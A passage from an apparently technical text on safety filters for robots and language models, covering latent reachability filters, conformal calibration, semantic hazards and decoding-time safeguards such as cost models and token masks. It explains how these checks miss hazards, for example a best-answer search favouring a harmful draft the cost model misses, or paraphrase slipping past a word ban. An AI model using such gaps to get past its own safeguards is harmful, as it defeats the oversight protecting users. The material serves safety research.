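The strictest guarantees assume that the machine measures its state and that engineers can write the constraint as a formula. A robot that relies on a camera does not measure its state, and engineers have no formula for rules such as "never hand a knife to a child" or a ban on harmful answers from a language model.

### When the distance comes from a camera

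Suppose the cart estimates its distance to the wall from the apparent width of a marking on it. The software assumes the marking is 50 centimetres wide, but someone has repainted it at 45. The marking now looks narrower, so the software reports 4 metres when the true distance is 3.6. If the cart is moving at 4 metres per second, the filter lets it coast until the reported distance is 4 metres and then brakes fully. The cart hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

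If the true distance is d and the software reports d + e, the filter enforces d + e ≥ speed²/4, which guarantees only that

d ≥ speed²/4 − e.

The filter doesn't correct the error, and a fixed safety margin doesn't help when nobody knows how large the error can be. A neural network that interprets images may be accurate to a centimetre on ten thousand of them and wrong by metres on the next because sunlight reflects off a wall.

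Some constraints don't involve distance. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the sweets fall out. No engineer has a usable formula for how the sweets slide inside the bag, but anyone can see in a picture whether they have spilled.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such pictures to build a filter:

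1. They train a world model on recordings of the robot. An encoder network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*, and another network predicts the next latent state for each action.
2. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ learns to give safe latent states a positive number and failures a negative one.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates a value for each latent state,

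   V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }.

4. During operation, the filter accepts an action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise, a safety policy learned together with V takes over.

Like ShieldVLA's margin estimates, V is a learned approximation of the safe set. A negative value means failure is inevitable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

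Over 50 runs of this task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the share of safe successes from 64 to 80 per cent. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real arm whose policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was secretly sealed. When the bag was open, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 64 per cent, but about a quarter of the 15 runs still had one. They note that even a perfect solution for V would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

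### What the latent state leaves out

A filter can't react to a danger that its latent state doesn't represent. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only an ordinary camera, which doesn't show temperature, it failed to lift the pan in 85 per cent of trials.

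With only the ordinary camera at run time, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials if the world model had also learned to predict the infrared images during training. However, it did so at more variable temperatures and often earlier than necessary. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but still couldn't determine the right time from the ordinary images.

An encoder can also discard information that the image does contain. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a block that appeared only in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes in which the same push was safe with the block in one place and hazardous with it in another. A standard world model gave both scenes in each pair almost identical latent states, so its filter made the same decision for both every time. If two latent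 states are exactly equal, even a better classifier can't tell the scenes apart, because it receives the same input for both.

### Turning errors into a probability

Engineers can't remove all these errors, but *conformal calibration* lets them limit how often a hazard gets past the filter. Suppose a classifier gives each proposed action a danger score between 0 and 1, and the filter refuses actions that score τ or more. The engineers collect n = 19 actions that ended badly and that played no part in training. They accept a miss rate δ of 10 per cent, sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest, and set τ to the score in position

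k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.1 × 20⌋ = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the lowest scores are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.55, then τ is 0.42.

The filter accepts a new hazard only if it scores below 0.42, which would make it the lowest or second lowest of the 20. If the new hazard comes from the same distribution as the other 19, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, however poor the classifier is.

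This is a chance constraint, and more data can't turn it into a hard one. Since k must be at least 1, a miss rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 recorded hazards, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. For a rate of zero, k is 0 and the method gives no threshold, so the filter would have to refuse everything.

The probability also applies to each hazard rather than to each run, so if a policy proposes many hazardous actions, the filter is still likely to miss at least one.

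Mootz and colleagues calibrated three filters for the maze at a level of 2 per cent. They used 598 hazards, so τ was the 11th lowest score. The filters differed only in the latent state they used:

| Source of the latent state | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
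| Separate network trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the target within sampling error, yet the world model's filter accepted 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. It still met the target because it caught nearly all collisions with the walls, which it could predict from the ball's measured position. An average over all hazards can therefore hide a kind of hazard that the filter detects poorly. The separate network did much better on the block, and the planner reached as many goals with it as without a filter. However, this network allowed wall contacts in 6 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent for the other two filters.

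When a calibrated filter lacks information, it compensates by blocking more actions. Kim and colleagues calibrated a filter on 50 spills of rice from an opaque bottle, with a target miss rate of 12 per cent. A full bottle then spilled in 14 per cent of 50 runs, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter allowed the motion in only 18 per cent of runs. A version with a touch sensor, which helps distinguish full bottles from empty ones, allowed it in 60 per cent, with the same rate of spills.

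The miss rate holds only if new hazards resemble the recorded ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that latent filters can underestimate danger in unfamiliar situations and miss even known kinds of failure. Like EnsembleDAgger, its method treats disagreement between several networks as a sign of danger, but the networks can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car entering a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the car crashed.

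Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next image. If the two differ, it searches a wider region around its next prediction and uses the lowest value of V it finds there. This steered the car away from the obstacle. A theorem limits how often the true prediction error exceeds the radius of that region. With the settings from their simulated robot-arm test, the limit is

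30 per cent of steps + 17/T

for a run of T steps, with 95 per cent confidence. In a 100-step run, the error could therefore exceed the radius in 47 per cent of steps. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter reacts to errors after they appear and offers no formal safety guarantee.

### Constraints of meaning

Handing a baby a toy and handing it a knife can require the same motion, so no limit on positions or speeds can distinguish them. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) built pairs of simulated tasks like these and fine-tuned four VLAs on the safe versions only. The demonstrations taught the models a skill but not when to avoid using it, so as the models became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. For example, the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, rose from 0 to 24 per cent on a safe pouring task and from 0 to 18 per cent on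 its hazardous counterpart, which involved electronics.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained the models on demonstrations of refusal, but the models came to rely on superficial cues, which failed when safe and hazardous scenes looked or sounded alike. They also used a separate vision-language model to judge each task, but it missed hazards that it didn't recognise.

Some rules about meaning have an exact physical equivalent. For example, a metal object causes a short circuit if it bridges two points at different voltages, so the filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) checks the geometry of the work area. If no engineer has translated the rule in advance, a vision-language model can try to. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues,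 2026), the model receives the scene and the instruction. It can reject the task outright, for example if the instruction is to put a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise, it names pairs of objects and a relation to avoid, such as a coffee cup passing above a laptop. A depth camera supplies the laptop's position, and a filter keeps the cup out of the space above it.

The filter can guard only against hazards that the model has named. With the researchers' structured tools, GPT-4o missed 7.5 per cent of hazards, GPT-6 missed 3.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 missed 10.8 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro with an ordinary prompt missed the fewest, 0.7 per cent, but its rate of wrongly rejecting tasks was 10.9 per cent. This much common sense is useful, but even a 0.7 per cent miss rate is far too high for a constraint that must never fail.

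Querying a large model is also too slow for every control step, so many filters identify the hazards only once, at the start. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead read the target from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many *attention heads*, components that determine which parts of the input influence each calculation. In π0.5, the researchers found one head that concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every other object as an obstacle and updates their positions 20 times a second. These are the averages over the four groups of tasks in SafeLIBERO, including a new version with moving obstacles:

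| Filter | Fixed obstacles: collided | Fixed obstacles: safe success | Moving obstacles: collided | Moving obstacles: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once, at the start | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

Continuous updating helps when obstacles move. With fixed obstacles, KNOWS collided somewhat more often than the filter that located the obstacle only once, using exact positions from the simulator. Park and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions partly to errors in locating objects and partly to the elbow and upper arm, which KNOWS does not account for. They call the KNOWS condition a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

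KNOWS can't prevent the robot from handing the knife to the child either. It exempts whatever the policy is reaching for, which would be first the knife and then the child.

A predictive world model can compare the likely outcomes of several actions. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, generate up to 16 short action sequences and use a world model to rank them by predicted progress and risk. A separate shield with no learned parameters rejects any sequence that breaks a geometric or mechanical limit. Over 600 simulated runs per version, the results were:

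| Version | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 18% | 54% |
| Shield only | 4% | 55% |
| World-model ranking only | 9% | 59% |
| Both | 3% | 62% |

The shield accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, and the further drop from 4 to 3 per cent could be due to chance. The world model mainly helped select more useful actions from those the shield permitted. It would be a weak safeguard on its own, since it missed 14 per cent of collisions in a separate prediction test. Zhong and colleagues state that the world model provides no guarantee, and that the shield covers only hazards in its own model of the robot and its surroundings.

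Another approach changes the VLA's internal activity. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction in the network's activations for each of many concepts, such as "knife" or "gasoline", and uses a language model to rate how harmful each one is. During operation, it adds up the strengths of the harmful concepts, weighted by these ratings, and weakens the most harmful ones if the total exceeds a threshold. Wen and colleagues report that this cut the success rate of attacks by more than 70 per cent. But harm often depends on how concepts relate to each other. "Give the knife to the child" and "take the knife away from the child" contain the same objects, so a sum over objects can easily give both the same score.

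### Language models

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers by minimising

−Σ ln π(next token | text so far).

Training a language model to imitate text by predicting the next token is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the dynamics add the token to the end of the text. Engineers therefore know the dynamics exactly, but they don't have a formula for harm that they could use to state the safety constraint.

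The usual substitute is a *cost model*, a network trained on people's judgements of which answers are harmful. In 2023, Dai and colleagues used one in *Safe RLHF*, which applied the Lagrangian method to a language model. Harmful answers had a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, and training aimed to keep the average at or below zero. This was a soft constraint, since nine answers with a cost of −1 could offset one with a cost of 9. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test questions had fallen from 53 to about 2.5 per cent.

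In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), Ji and colleagues aim to generate safe answers with probability one. They leave the model's parameters unchanged and add the remaining safety budget to the state, as in Sauté RL. They then search for a good answer, heavily penalising any that exceeds the budget. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, the optimal solution is almost surely safe according to the cost model.

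The cost model can still miss harmful answers, and a search for the best answer may favour the ones it misses. Suppose 20 of 100 draft answers are harmful and the cost model misses 5 per cent of harmful answers. On average, one harmful draft passes the check along with the 80 harmless ones. If the user asked for something dangerous, that draft may look the most helpful, in which case the search will select it.

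A *token mask* gives a truly hard guarantee. Before each token, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, so the model can't choose one. The mask has to look ahead, just as the cart's filter does. Suppose an answer may have at most 20 characters and must close every bracket it opens. The safe set contains the texts for which

characters left ≥ brackets still open.

If a model must write balanced brackets within a limit of 20 characters, then after ten opening brackets its only safe action is to close one. For many formats, a program can compute all the permitted tokens in advance, as Willard and Louf showed in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023).

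But a mask controls only the format of the output. It can ensure that the dose on a medical form is between 0 and 500 milligrams, but not that the dose is right for the patient. A mask that permits only digits can even make the content worse, because a model that would have written "unknown" has to invent a number. Banning dangerous words doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can describe the same thing in other words, and the ban also blocks warnings.

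Constraints on generated text can be enforced in much the same way as constraints on robots. A program can even hold back an entire answer, check it and replace it with a fixed refusal before anyone sees it, whereas a robot arm can't take back a movement. The constraints themselves are much less alike, because the same sentence about which medicines are dangerous together can protect one reader and help another poison someone. Even complete knowledge of the text and its dynamics doesn't show which reader will receive it.
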